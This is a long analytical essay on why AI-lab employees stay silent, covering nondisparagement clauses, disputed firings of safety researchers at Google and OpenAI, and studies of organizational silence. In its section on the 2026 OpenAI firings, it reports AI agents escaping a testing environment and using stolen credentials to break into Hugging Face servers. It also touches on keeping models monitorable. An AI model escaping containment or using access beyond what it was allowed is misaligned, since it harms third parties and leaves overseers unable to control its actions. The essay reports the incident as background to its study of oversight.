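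Before the laws changed, few reviewers probably faced a serious risk of a lawsuit. More than 100 employers had gone to court to make Glassdoor identify reviewers, mostly without success, but the site held millions of reviews. Companies could also press reviewers without suing them. One employment lawyer recommended sending the reviewer a copy of the agreement and a strong letter, which might be enough to get the review removed. Fear of an agreement could also silence someone without a letter. Pariss Athena described the racism she had experienced at a large technology company on a podcast, then almost immediately asked the host to take the episode down. She had forgotten signing an NDA as an intern there, and was afraid of what the company might do.

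Someone with a warning about AI is more likely to approach a journalist than to write a Glassdoor review. Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025), in *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, found that after states weakened NDAs covering misconduct, the business press published more articles about the affected companies, and the coverage became more negative. The increase was concentrated among companies with many employees and a lot of media attention, which also describes Google. But these laws protected people who disclosed misconduct, and much of what worries AI researchers is legal, so narrowing NDAs in the same way might not help them much.

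### Secret clauses and canary statements

A nondisparagement clause can mislead the public even when everyone who speaks is sincere. Suppose ten people have left Judith's team, and six think the lab handles risk well while four think it handles it badly. If they are all free to talk, a reporter who calls them hears six favourable opinions and four critical ones. If all ten have signed a nondisparagement clause and obey it, the reporter hears only the favourable opinions, because the four critics decline to comment. Unless she knows about the clause, she may well conclude that nobody who left has serious complaints.

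Someone who knows about the nondisparagement clause has to give less weight to former employees' praise of the lab, even when they would have said the same thing without a contract. This also hurts a lab that deserves its good reputation, because its former employees can no longer vouch for it convincingly.

This matters most when someone who signed takes a job that requires judging the lab independently, such as advising a government or testing the lab's models. The LessWrong post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* drew attention to former OpenAI staff who had taken such jobs without saying publicly whether they were still bound. Some readers thought this silence was a breach of trust. Others replied that a former employee might have forgotten the clause or been ready to ignore it, and that critics should first find a case where it had changed what that person said, but outsiders would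 struggle to find such a case.

A former lab employee can try to solve this with a canary statement, which says that she has signed nothing that limits her criticism of the company. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners used to detect gas. Internet companies later adopted the idea by regularly announcing that they had received no secret government orders, so that users could suspect one if the announcements stopped. The method relies on the fact that a contract can forbid someone to mention it but can hardly make her announce that it doesn't exist.

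How much an outsider learns from a missing canary depends on how many of the people who are free to speak publish one. Suppose 100 people have left a lab and 50 of them are bound by a nondisparagement clause. If 45 of the 50 free people publish a canary, 55 people remain silent and 91% of them are bound. If only five publish one, 95 remain silent and 53% of them are bound, barely more than the 50% the outsider would have guessed anyway.

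OpenAI's former employees behaved more like the second group. About half a dozen privately told the journalist who had broken the story that the company had released them from the clause, but most of those released said nothing in public. Some did not want to be associated with a controversy, and others had no plans to criticise OpenAI and may have considered their contract private, so their silence was weak evidence that they were still bound.

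A company can do more than its former employees to make clear who is bound by a nondisparagement clause. Anthropic has said that people who signed one may say so, which means someone who is still bound can tell a reporter directly. DeepMind's clause is public, but an outsider still can't tell which of its researchers have it in their contracts. A former employee who says they are free to criticise a lab may still own shares in it, so a reader would want to know about both the contract and the shares.

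### The employers' case

Employers reasonably worry that an angry former employee will say unfair things about them. The Financial Times' *The NDA boom is bad for both employers and workers* (2021) accepts this but points out that employers can already sue for defamation. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, so a nondisparagement clause mostly adds power over true statements and honest opinions.

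A large AI company can respond to a former researcher's criticism by publishing its own account, and it has much more of the relevant information than she does. This weakens two arguments the company might make for a nondisparagement clause, though both have some force. The first is that defamation cases are slow, expensive and hard to win. The second is that the public gives a former researcher's opinion more weight than it deserves, because she saw only part of the organisation.

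Companies also want to protect their secrets, and a person who criticises her employer may also reveal something confidential. The NDA already forbids that. In the finance experiment, where every contract kept its confidentiality terms, Cowgill and colleagues found no sign that removing the noncompete led workers to leak secrets, and they could rule out even small effects. They did not test nondisparagement clauses, and a freelance recruiter knows far fewer valuable secrets than a DeepMind researcher. Still, the result suggests that a company can drop one restriction without weakening the others.

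Secrecy may also benefit workers. Sockin and colleagues considered whether companies earn more when their secrets are safe and share the gains with staff, who then give them better ratings that are deserved. The Glassdoor results fit better with the view that NDAs hide bad experiences. deHaan and colleagues found that companies filled vacancies more quickly after the new laws, so the laws may have helped some employers.

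A nondisparagement clause is easiest to justify when it settles a dispute. An employee who has fallen out with her company may want the argument to end as much as the company does. By then she knows what she is promising not to talk about, she can ask for money in return, and the company can promise not to criticise her either. But people who had no part in the negotiation may need the information the two sides have agreed to withhold. A settlement could solve much of this problem by exempting safety concerns, setting an end date and letting both sides disclose that the agreement exists.

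Little of this applies to a clause that people sign when they are hired. DeepMind's recruits could not know what they were giving up, and there was no dispute to settle. If Google means what it says about not enforcing the clause against former staff, the clause no longer protects it from their unfair criticism either, and the company would lose very little by deleting it from the old contracts.

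## When a lab fires someone who raised safety concerns, what can outsiders know?

A company that gives up its nondisparagement clauses can still fire employees who speak out. When a lab fires someone who has raised safety concerns, it usually gives an unrelated reason, such as leaking information, and the employee usually calls that an excuse. Outsiders struggle to tell who is right because the company holds most of the evidence.

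### Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell at Google

In 2020, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. Google was building large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Gebru, Mitchell and academics outside the company wrote a paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, warning that these models use a lot of energy, pick up prejudices from the text they learn from, and produce fluent writing that readers can mistake for understanding.

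That November, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. She asked who had reviewed it and how they had decided, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree a date to leave. She also criticised the company's record on diversity in an email to an internal group for women in AI research.

On December 2, a manager replied to Gebru that Google accepted her resignation. The manager said she should leave sooner than she had proposed, because parts of her email to the group fell short of what Google expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that reviewers needed two weeks and Gebru's team had given them a day. He also said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru answered that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

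Gebru's email to the group and Dean's message both became public, and Gebru quoted the manager's reply. From these, outsiders can tell that she set conditions for staying and that Google chose the day she left, but not whether Google would have blocked another paper that arrived as late. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher, wrote publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for how well they covered earlier research. That is some evidence that Google held Gebru to a stricter standard, though it comes from one person.

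Mitchell criticised Google, publicly and inside the company, for its treatment of Gebru. She reportedly used a script to search her work messages for evidence of how colleagues had treated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and moved confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had tried to use her position to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal.

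Her answer explains why she might have collected files, but it doesn't establish whether Google's rules allowed her to. Google has not published its review of her conduct, so outsiders cannot check what the files contained or how the company had treated other staff who copied similar material.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger thezvi relays Aschenbrenner's account from a June 2024 podcast. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said he shared it with colleagues and some executives and then, after a serious security incident, with board members. He said the human resources department gave him a formal warning for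 going to the board.

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that OpenAI also fired Pavel Izmailov, who worked on AI reasoning. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had joined the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Some outsiders therefore suspected a motive unrelated to leaks or security. Silicon UK reported that the firings followed an internal investigation, and that it was unclear what the two men had allegedly leaked.

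According to Aschenbrenner, the leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comments. He said he had taken out the sensitive details and that OpenAI staff often shared drafts this way. He said that when he asked what had been confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said OpenAI told him the security memo was the reason it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

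If he is right, OpenAI punished him for sharing the document and made the penalty harsher because of the memo. OpenAI denies the second part. A spokeswoman told The New York Times that July that the company appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they had not led to his departure. Neither the memo nor the document is public. Seeing the document would at least let readers judge whether it contained anything secret.

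### Ryan Beiermeister at OpenAI

Ryan Beiermeister led the OpenAI team that writes the rules for how people may use the company's products. She opposed "adult mode", a plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. According to the Wall Street Journal, she told colleagues she doubted OpenAI could keep this material away from teenagers.

OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. She called the allegation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

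This is the hardest of the disputes to judge from outside, because an allegation of discrimination depends on what happened between colleagues, and OpenAI could hardly publish its evidence without exposing the man involved. When a company alleges a leak, outsiders can at least ask what the employee shared and whether it was secret. Here the public knows only that Beiermeister objected to a product, then went on leave, then lost her job, and those events could have happened in that order whether or not the allegation is true.

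### Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and get information they needed for a task, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Huo reported that researchers from METR and Redwood Research were able to examine OpenAI's internal records of the incident.

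According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Tomek Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI, and Mikita Balesni also worked on the company's own investigation. Balesni was also working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow what a model is doing and why. Jasmine Wang, a program manager on the safety team, had coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for such a slowdown.

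In September, all three posted on X to call for pacing or draw attention to safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reports by TechCrunch and CNBC. So they had discussed risk inside the company, with outside researchers and in public.

The Wall Street Journal reported on October 1 that OpenAI had fired them. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

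OpenAI first said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, a spokesperson told TechCrunch that an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct". OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not tell TechCrunch which policies they had broken. In a public statement on October 9, it said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

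The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons in private:

- Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details and put nothing in writing.
- Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He said he had never shared any.
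- Wang wrote that OpenAI gave her access to an executive's email as the reason. She said the company had granted her that access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. When she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

On October 8, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model might make it harder to monitor. They also denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Korbak believed he had followed the company's policies and norms. They wrote that Balesni had the support of board members and executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

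The letter's most important claim may be that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. OpenAI says the researchers broke "clear policies". If the rules for talking to METR changed from week to week, a researcher could easily have broken one in good faith. This would not help Wang, though, because the reason she reports for her firing has nothing to do with METR.

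OpenAI also gave journalists a memo from an unnamed research leader, which it said had gone to staff the day before the letter appeared. The leader praised the three researchers' work, agreed with their recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The memo shows what OpenAI told its staff, but it is not independent evidence of why the company fired anyone.

The memo and Korbak's account could also both be sincere. To Korbak, telling METR about a problem was part of his job and a way of making AI safer. Someone in charge of information security might see the same message only as an unauthorised disclosure. OpenAI would then say it had fired him for how he handled information, and he would say it had fired him for safety work, with both referring to the same message.

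More details emerged later that month. OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The setting automatically deletes messages after a chosen time. Someone leaking secrets would want to use it, but so would many people who work in security and prefer not to keep old chats. The setting may also have deleted messages that could have proved or disproved a leak.

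On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman about the firing of people they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by November 13, including what the three had shared, with whom, why it was a firing offence, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter puts political pressure on OpenAI, but the lawmakers had not investigated the firings, and a letter from individual members of Congress cannot force a company to answer.

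Nearly everything public about this dispute comes from one of the two sides and dates from after the firings. The public has not seen the findings of OpenAI's investigation, the policies that applied at the time or the messages in question. Bot Mutiny said on October 11 that it knew of no outside review of either side's account. METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR. METR depends on labs for access to their models and records, so it has a reason to stay out of the argument.

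| Who | Concern and audience | Company's reason | Employee's answer | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gebru, 2020 | Harms of language models, diversity at Google; managers and colleagues | She resigned, and her email was unfit for a manager | She did not resign | Her email, Dean's message, part of a manager's reply |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Google's treatment of Gebru; the company and the public | She took confidential files | She was raising concerns about inequity | Statements from both sides |
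| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Weak security; executives and the board | He leaked information | The document held no secrets, and his memo led to the firing | His own account and a company denial |
| Beiermeister, 2026 | Sexual content in ChatGPT; colleagues | She discriminated against a man | The allegation is false | Statements from both sides |
| Balesni, Korbak and Wang, 2026 | Monitoring and the pace of AI; colleagues, outside researchers and the public | They repeatedly mishandled sensitive information | They did their jobs, and the reasons are pretexts | Their letter and posts, OpenAI's statements and memo |

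### How a real breach and retaliation can coexist

Suppose Judith sends a test schedule to METR from her personal email, which her company forbids. Three colleagues did the same last year and received a reminder about the rule. A month after sending the schedule, Judith complains to her board about the shortened biology test, and the company fires her. The company can truthfully say that she broke a clear policy on sensitive information, even though she would still have her job if she had not complained.

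It therefore helps to ask how the company would have treated someone who broke the same rule but never complained. Courts ask versions of this question, and their answer can depend on which side has the burden of proof.

Raising a concern can also lead an employee to break company rules. To prove that something is wrong, she may copy documents, as Google said Mitchell did, or show them to someone outside the company. Even if a rule is sensible and the company enforces it against everyone, people with concerns will still break it more often than people without them.

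Raising a concern can also lead a lab to investigate that employee more closely. Suppose 80 of a lab's 200 safety staff have broken some rule about information in the past year. The lab checks the phones of its ten most outspoken critics on the safety staff, finds that four have broken a rule, and fires them. Each firing is for a real breach, but the other 76 rule-breakers keep their jobs because nobody checked their phones.

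The person who decides to fire an employee may not know that someone else wanted to retaliate. A manager who resents Judith's complaint could report her email to the security team, which investigates honestly and recommends firing her. American lawyers call this the cat's paw problem, after a fable in which a monkey tricks a cat into pulling chestnuts out of a fire. The security team could sincerely deny any retaliation, even though Judith would have kept her job if the manager hadn't resented her complaint.

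Outsiders can also be too quick to see retaliation. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* points out that technology companies hire idealistic people specifically to build safeguards into their products. Such people raise concerns all the time. If 60% of a lab's safety team had recently publicly called for more caution, and the lab fired three members of the team for reasons unrelated to speech, there would be about a 22% chance that all three had made such a call. The press also pays less attention when a lab fires someone who never complained, so the firings the public hears about tend to look like retaliation.

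### What evidence would tell them apart

Written reasons from the time of the firing would help, because a company that has recorded which rule it says the employee broke, and how, cannot easily change its story later. In October, OpenAI's public explanation grew from mishandling information to a pattern of misconduct, but the two versions are compatible. The reason Wang was given privately is consistent with both, since reading an executive's email could count as mishandling sensitive information. However, OpenAI's public statements cover three people who report being told different things, and the company could have a good case against one of them and a poor case against another.

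Timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. The Information published its article about Astra on September 1, the three researchers posted on X during September, and OpenAI fired them around the end of the month. That sequence could fit either a search for the source of a leak or anger about the posts. It would help more to know when OpenAI opened its investigation and what prompted it. If the investigation began before the posts, they can't have caused it, although OpenAI might still have been reacting to something the researchers had said internally.

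The best evidence would be how the company treated other people who did the same thing. If many OpenAI employees used disappearing messages with outside researchers and only the outspoken ones lost their jobs, that would strongly suggest retaliation. If OpenAI had also fired people for this who had never raised a concern, its account would be much more believable. An answer to the House Democrats' question about other firings would provide only part of this evidence, because the question does not cover people who broke the same rules and kept their jobs. Le Roux's remark about Google's reviewers is the closest any of the four disputes comes to such a comparison.

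An independent reviewer could read the policies, the messages and the records of similar cases, and then publish only whether the employee broke a rule and whether others had received the same penalty. OpenAI did something similar after its board fired and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. The law firm WilmerHale investigated, and the company published a summary of the findings. A reviewer whom the company chose and paid would not convince everyone, but would have seen more of the evidence than the public has.

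### Why companies stay vague

Companies have good reasons not to explain a firing in public. The explanation may expose other people, such as the colleague in Beiermeister's case or the employees whose data Google said Mitchell had taken. If the company wrongly accuses a fired employee of a specific act, she may sue for defamation. If she sues over the firing itself, her lawyers will look for contradictions in everything the company has said. And describing exactly what someone leaked may spread the leak further.

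Outsiders can't learn much from a lab's vagueness alone about why it fired someone. A lab that was retaliating would want to be vague because it would have no good explanation to give, but a lab with a legitimate reason might be vague too.

These reasons are weaker when the employee asks for an explanation. Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to the three of them with any specific concerns, and predicted that it would not. A private letter would not have violated his privacy, though OpenAI's lawyers might still have worried about how he would use it in court. Minnesota law addresses part of this problem. It lets an employee who loses her job ask for the true reason in writing, and bars her from suing her former employer for defamation over the answer. California, where OpenAI is based, has no such general rule.

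### What the people who stay conclude

A vague explanation can frighten colleagues even when the firing was justified. Imagine that Judith talks to METR every week, posts about AI risk on X and uses disappearing messages with friends at other labs. Her company fires a colleague who did all three, and tells staff only that he mishandled sensitive information. Judith can't tell which of these habits got him fired, so the safe choice is to give up all three. If the company had explained that he sent METR an unredacted file, she would check her files more carefully and keep talking to METR.

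The fired OpenAI researchers wrote that their former colleagues had already become afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier, and they worried that OpenAI might use the firings to justify giving METR less access. Wang wrote that staff would conclude that they "could be next, without being told why". The three have an interest in saying so, and nobody appears to have surveyed the people who remain, but fear would be a reasonable reaction to what OpenAI has made public. The memo's promise not to fire people for raising concerns does little to reassure someone in Judith's position, because she already knew she could raise concerns and needs to know what she may show METR while doing so.

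### How much secrecy a lab needs

A lab needs to be able to fire people for leaking. Its models and training methods are worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, as Aschenbrenner argued in his memo. A criminal might learn how to repeat the Hugging Face attack from records of the incident. If raising a concern protected an employee from every later accusation, someone who expected to lose her job could protect herself by complaining first. A lab that could not punish careless sharing would probably let fewer outsiders in, which would make it harder for organisations like METR to do their work.

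Security therefore justifies strict rules about what staff may share, and sometimes firing a person who meant well. It also justifies keeping the details from the public, but it is a poor reason to keep them from the person who was fired. If OpenAI told Korbak in writing which messages to METR broke its rules, it would reveal nothing to him that he had not written himself.

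## Why do people stay silent when nothing forbids them to speak?

Contracts and firings explain only some of the silence at AI labs. Employees of ordinary companies also keep quiet about serious problems, even when they have signed nothing and nobody has threatened them. Researchers call this organizational silence when it is widespread, and have studied it in hospitals, factories, banks and consulting firms. They repeatedly find that people stay silent because they fear what will happen or believe that speaking up won't change anything.

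### Leaving, complaining or keeping quiet

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman argued that someone unhappy with an organisation can leave it, which he called exit, or try to change it from within, which he called voice. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and so more likely to try voice first. Hirschman also argued that when exit is easy, the people who care most about quality are often the first to go, and the organisation loses its best critics.

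An unhappy employee can also stay and say nothing. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) reports that later research on Hirschman's model found that people often do not speak up.

One cause is a reluctance to deliver bad news, which the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser described in 1970 and called the mum effect. In their experiment, participants learned that somebody had phoned with good or bad news for a stranger, and they were more willing to pass on the good news. They were reluctant to deliver the bad news even though they had no boss to please and had not caused it.

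Hierarchy seems to strengthen the mum effect. In several studies that Milliken and colleagues review, subordinates toned down bad news for their superiors. They seemed most likely to do so if they wanted a promotion or did not trust their boss, though the evidence is inconsistent. Small changes can add up as a message moves upward. Suppose Judith writes that her team never ran the hardest trials. Her manager reports that "some trials are outstanding", and the director tells the chief executive that testing is "substantially complete". Nobody has lied, but the chief executive does not know that the hardest trials never happened.

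In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) shifted the focus from individuals to whole organisations. They proposed that silence starts with managers' beliefs, for instance that employees mostly look after themselves, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves and don't ask for criticism. Employees then compare experiences and come to share the view that speaking up is dangerous and pointless. The paper presented a theory without new data, but the conditions it describes are common. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

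### What 40 employees kept to themselves

Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from finance, consulting, advertising and other industries to find out what people withhold and why. Thirty-four had at some point felt unable to raise an important concern with their bosses, and only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

Fifteen people said they had kept quiet about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, the most common subject. Fourteen had kept quiet about how the organisation worked or performed, and eight about an ethical or fairness issue. Some could talk freely about their own projects but not about the organisation more generally.

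People often gave several reasons for their silence. Twelve feared that others would see them as troublemakers or complainers, and 11 feared damaging a relationship they depended on. Ten thought speaking would make no difference. Nine feared punishment, such as losing their job or a promotion, and eight did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else.

Punishment came fourth, behind two fears about what other people would think. Milliken and colleagues suggest that being labeled a troublemaker could ruin an employee's career even if nobody decides to retaliate. Her colleagues hear her questions as attacks and stop inviting her to discussions. She then finds it harder to get information and help, so her work gets worse, which seems to confirm the label. They present this sequence as speculation, though it matches what several people told them.

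Twenty-six of the 34 said that colleagues also knew about the problem and were uncomfortable raising it. Many had learned to stay quiet by watching what happened to other people, as OpenAI staff may have done after the firings in 2026.

The interviewees were part-time business students who had volunteered for a study about speaking up, so the figure of 34 out of 40 may not hold for employees in general. People also don't always know their own motives, and they may find it easier to tell an interviewer "it was pointless" than "I was scared".

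### Why better teams seemed to make more mistakes

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, expected to find that well-led hospital teams made fewer medication errors. She compared eight units in two hospitals, where trained investigators had counted errors for six months using patient charts, visits and confidential reports. The units with higher-rated managers appeared to be making more errors. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper, gives a correlation of 0.74 between staff ratings of their nurse manager's coaching and the number of errors detected.

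Edmondson's explanation was that staff in units with better coaching were more willing to report errors. Two further results support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only because someone had volunteered them, but 0.31 for errors that investigators also found in the charts. A second researcher, who had not seen any of the data, ranked the units by how openly people discussed mistakes, and his ranking closely matched the error counts, with one exception. However, eight units is a very small sample, and Edmondson could not measure how many errors people had actually made.

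It is hard to judge an AI lab by the number of safety concerns its staff raise. A lab that receives three a year may have few problems, or its employees may be afraid to speak up. A lab that receives 60 may be safer despite the higher count.

Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, applied psychological safety, an older idea about individuals, to teams. She defined it as a team's shared belief that nobody will embarrass, reject or punish a member for speaking up. In her study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety asked for more help, sought more feedback and talked more about errors. A member of one team with little of it complained that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

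Psychological safety accounted for 63% of the differences between teams in this behaviour when members rated the behaviour themselves, but only about a third when outside observers rated it. The first figure is probably too high because the same people rated both the safety and the behaviour, and someone who likes her team may give it good marks for everything.

Later studies found more modest links. Frazier, Fainshmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Safety*, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people. Across individuals, psychological safety correlated at 0.52 with sharing information and 0.31 with speaking up. Psychological safety therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the differences in how much people speak up, so a lab could make its teams feel much safer and still hear little from them.

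### Fear and futility

An employee who is afraid and one who thinks speaking is pointless look the same to their manager, since both say nothing. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) found that the difference matters. The meta-analysis compared voice (how much people speak up) with silence (how much they deliberately hold back). The correlation was only −0.15, so people who speak up a lot hold back almost as much as anyone else.

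Over a year, an employee can speak up about many issues and stay silent about many others. For example, Judith might report 20 flaws in the test software and never mention that the director stopped the biology test, and her manager would still think of her as outspoken.

Voice and silence also had different causes. Psych Safety's *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a summary of the same paper, reports that the meta-analysis covered 162 papers and gives the share of the explained differences that belongs to each cause:

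| | Belief that speaking can change something | Psychological safety |
|---|---|---|
| How much people speak up | 67% | 28% |
| How much they hold back | 11% | 85% |

A second study followed employees for six months and found the same pattern. Their beliefs predicted how much they later spoke up or held back, but their behaviour did not predict their later beliefs, which makes it more likely that the beliefs came first.

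A company that wants to hear about problems therefore needs anonymous channels and protection from punishment, which should reduce how much people hold back. To get them to volunteer more, it also has to show that it acts on what they say. If Judith's lab promised never to punish anyone for raising a concern but had never delayed a launch, she might still not raise one. The two causes overlap, since a quarter of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave futility as a reason for staying silent.

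Staying silent may also wear people down. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies, found a correlation of 0.36 between burnout and a combined measure of more silence and less speaking up. This may be because exhausted people have less energy to complain, but if silence contributes to burnout, some people who keep quiet will eventually leave.

### Can a company make people feel safer?

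Most of this research is observational, so it can't prove that raising psychological safety would make people speak. Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe (2022), in *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams*, ran an experiment with about 1,000 teams at Sandoz, then part of the drug company Novartis. They randomly assigned the managers to three groups. One group received emails encouraging frequent one-to-one meetings about what each employee needed and hoped for. A second received similar emails that advised discussing obstacles to getting work done. The third learned only that a study of meeting habits was under way.

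After six weeks, psychological safety had risen by 1.8 points more in the first group than in the third group, on a 100-point scale where the average was already 83. This effect was small, at 0.16 of a standard deviation, though emails cost little to send and managers were free to ignore them. Teams that started in the lowest third for psychological safety gained more, about 4.4 points. The advice about obstacles had a smaller average effect, which could have been chance. About half of the teams had enough survey answers for the analysis.

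The emails did not change how staff felt about the company as a whole: they were no more likely to agree with the statement "I feel free to speak my mind without fear of negative consequences." A good manager could therefore make Judith comfortable telling him about the shortened test and leave her just as afraid of the director. At a lab, a safety concern often has to reach people outside the team, beyond the manager's influence.

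### Rules nobody wrote down

Some people stay silent without weighing the risks. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, interviewed employees of a large corporation and found that they kept even helpful suggestions to themselves because of beliefs they took for granted. Three further studies found that other workers held the same beliefs, and that these beliefs helped to predict silence even after the researchers accounted for other known causes.

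There are five of these beliefs, and Judith could apply every one to the shortened test:

| Unspoken rule | What Judith might think |
|---|---|
| The boss will take criticism of the work personally | The director designed this schedule, so he'll think I'm attacking him |
| Don't speak without solid data or a solution | I can't prove that the last six days would have found anything |
| Don't go over the boss's head | I can't write to the board before I've talked to him |
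| Don't embarrass the boss in front of others | I can't ask about it at the launch meeting |
| Speaking up hurts your career | People who delay launches don't get promoted |

Only the last of these reasons is plainly about punishment. According to a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people sometimes experience their reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than strong fear. Judith might sincerely say that she isn't afraid of anyone and that it just wasn't the right moment, so a promise not to retaliate would do little to get her to speak up.

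Each rule is sometimes good advice. Evidence makes a complaint stronger, and a director who hears about a problem in private may fix it faster. But together the rules can leave no opportunity to speak. If Judith has to have proof, for example, she needs the results of trials that never took place.

### When everyone thinks they are alone

People can also stay silent because they misjudge what the rest of their group thinks. Psychologists use the term "pluralistic ignorance" for cases where most people in a group privately hold one view but wrongly think that most of the others disagree. NYU Stern compares organizational silence to the story of the emperor's new clothes, in which everyone can see that the emperor is naked but nobody wants to be the first to say so.

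Suppose Judith and nine colleagues are in the meeting where the director announces that the biology test will stop on day four. Eight of the ten, including Judith, privately think this is a mistake. The director asks for objections, and nobody speaks.

Judith knows that she kept quiet out of nervousness, but she assumes her colleagues are braver. She had thought each of them had a 50% chance of being worried, and that a worried colleague would have a 50% chance of objecting. Out of 100 such colleagues, 50 would be worried, and 25 of those would keep quiet, as would the 50 who were not worried. Only 25 of the 75 silent people would be worried, so Judith now puts the chance that any one of her colleagues shares her concern at one in three. She concludes that about three of the nine agree with her. In fact seven do, and each of them may be making the same mistake about her.

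If she had realised that her colleagues were as nervous as she was, and would object only 5% of the time when they disagreed, she would have learned almost nothing from their silence. She would still have expected four or five of them to agree with her. The director may sincerely believe that the whole team supported him. He could have learned what they thought by asking everyone to write down their view before the discussion.

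Pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what others think, can't explain most of the silence that Milliken and colleagues heard about, because 26 of the 34 silent employees knew that coworkers saw the problem too. It matters more where people don't talk privately, or where a problem is so new that nobody knows what the others think. It can also affect who signs a public letter.

### The Columbia accident

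The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows how several of these causes can combine in an organisation of highly trained engineers. According to NASA (2011), a piece of foam up to 27 inches long broke off the fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and struck the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. Engineers found the strike on film the next day but could not see how much damage it had done. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

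The engineers did speak up at first. The accident board's account, published by Spaceflight Now, lists three separate requests for images of the shuttle Columbia in orbit and at least eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage. Bob Page, who chaired the group that had studied the launch film, made the first request to Wayne Hale, a manager who knew how to ask the military for pictures.

None of the requests succeeded. *Shuttle Inquiry Uncovers Flaws in Communication* (Wald and Schwartz, 2003) reported that the leader of the mission management team did not know about the three requests, that NASA withdrew one of them, and that a senior official turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) gives a fuller account. The team's leader, Linda Ham, had heard that someone might want images. She asked other managers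 whether they needed any and stopped the effort when none did. She did not ask the engineers assessing the damage.

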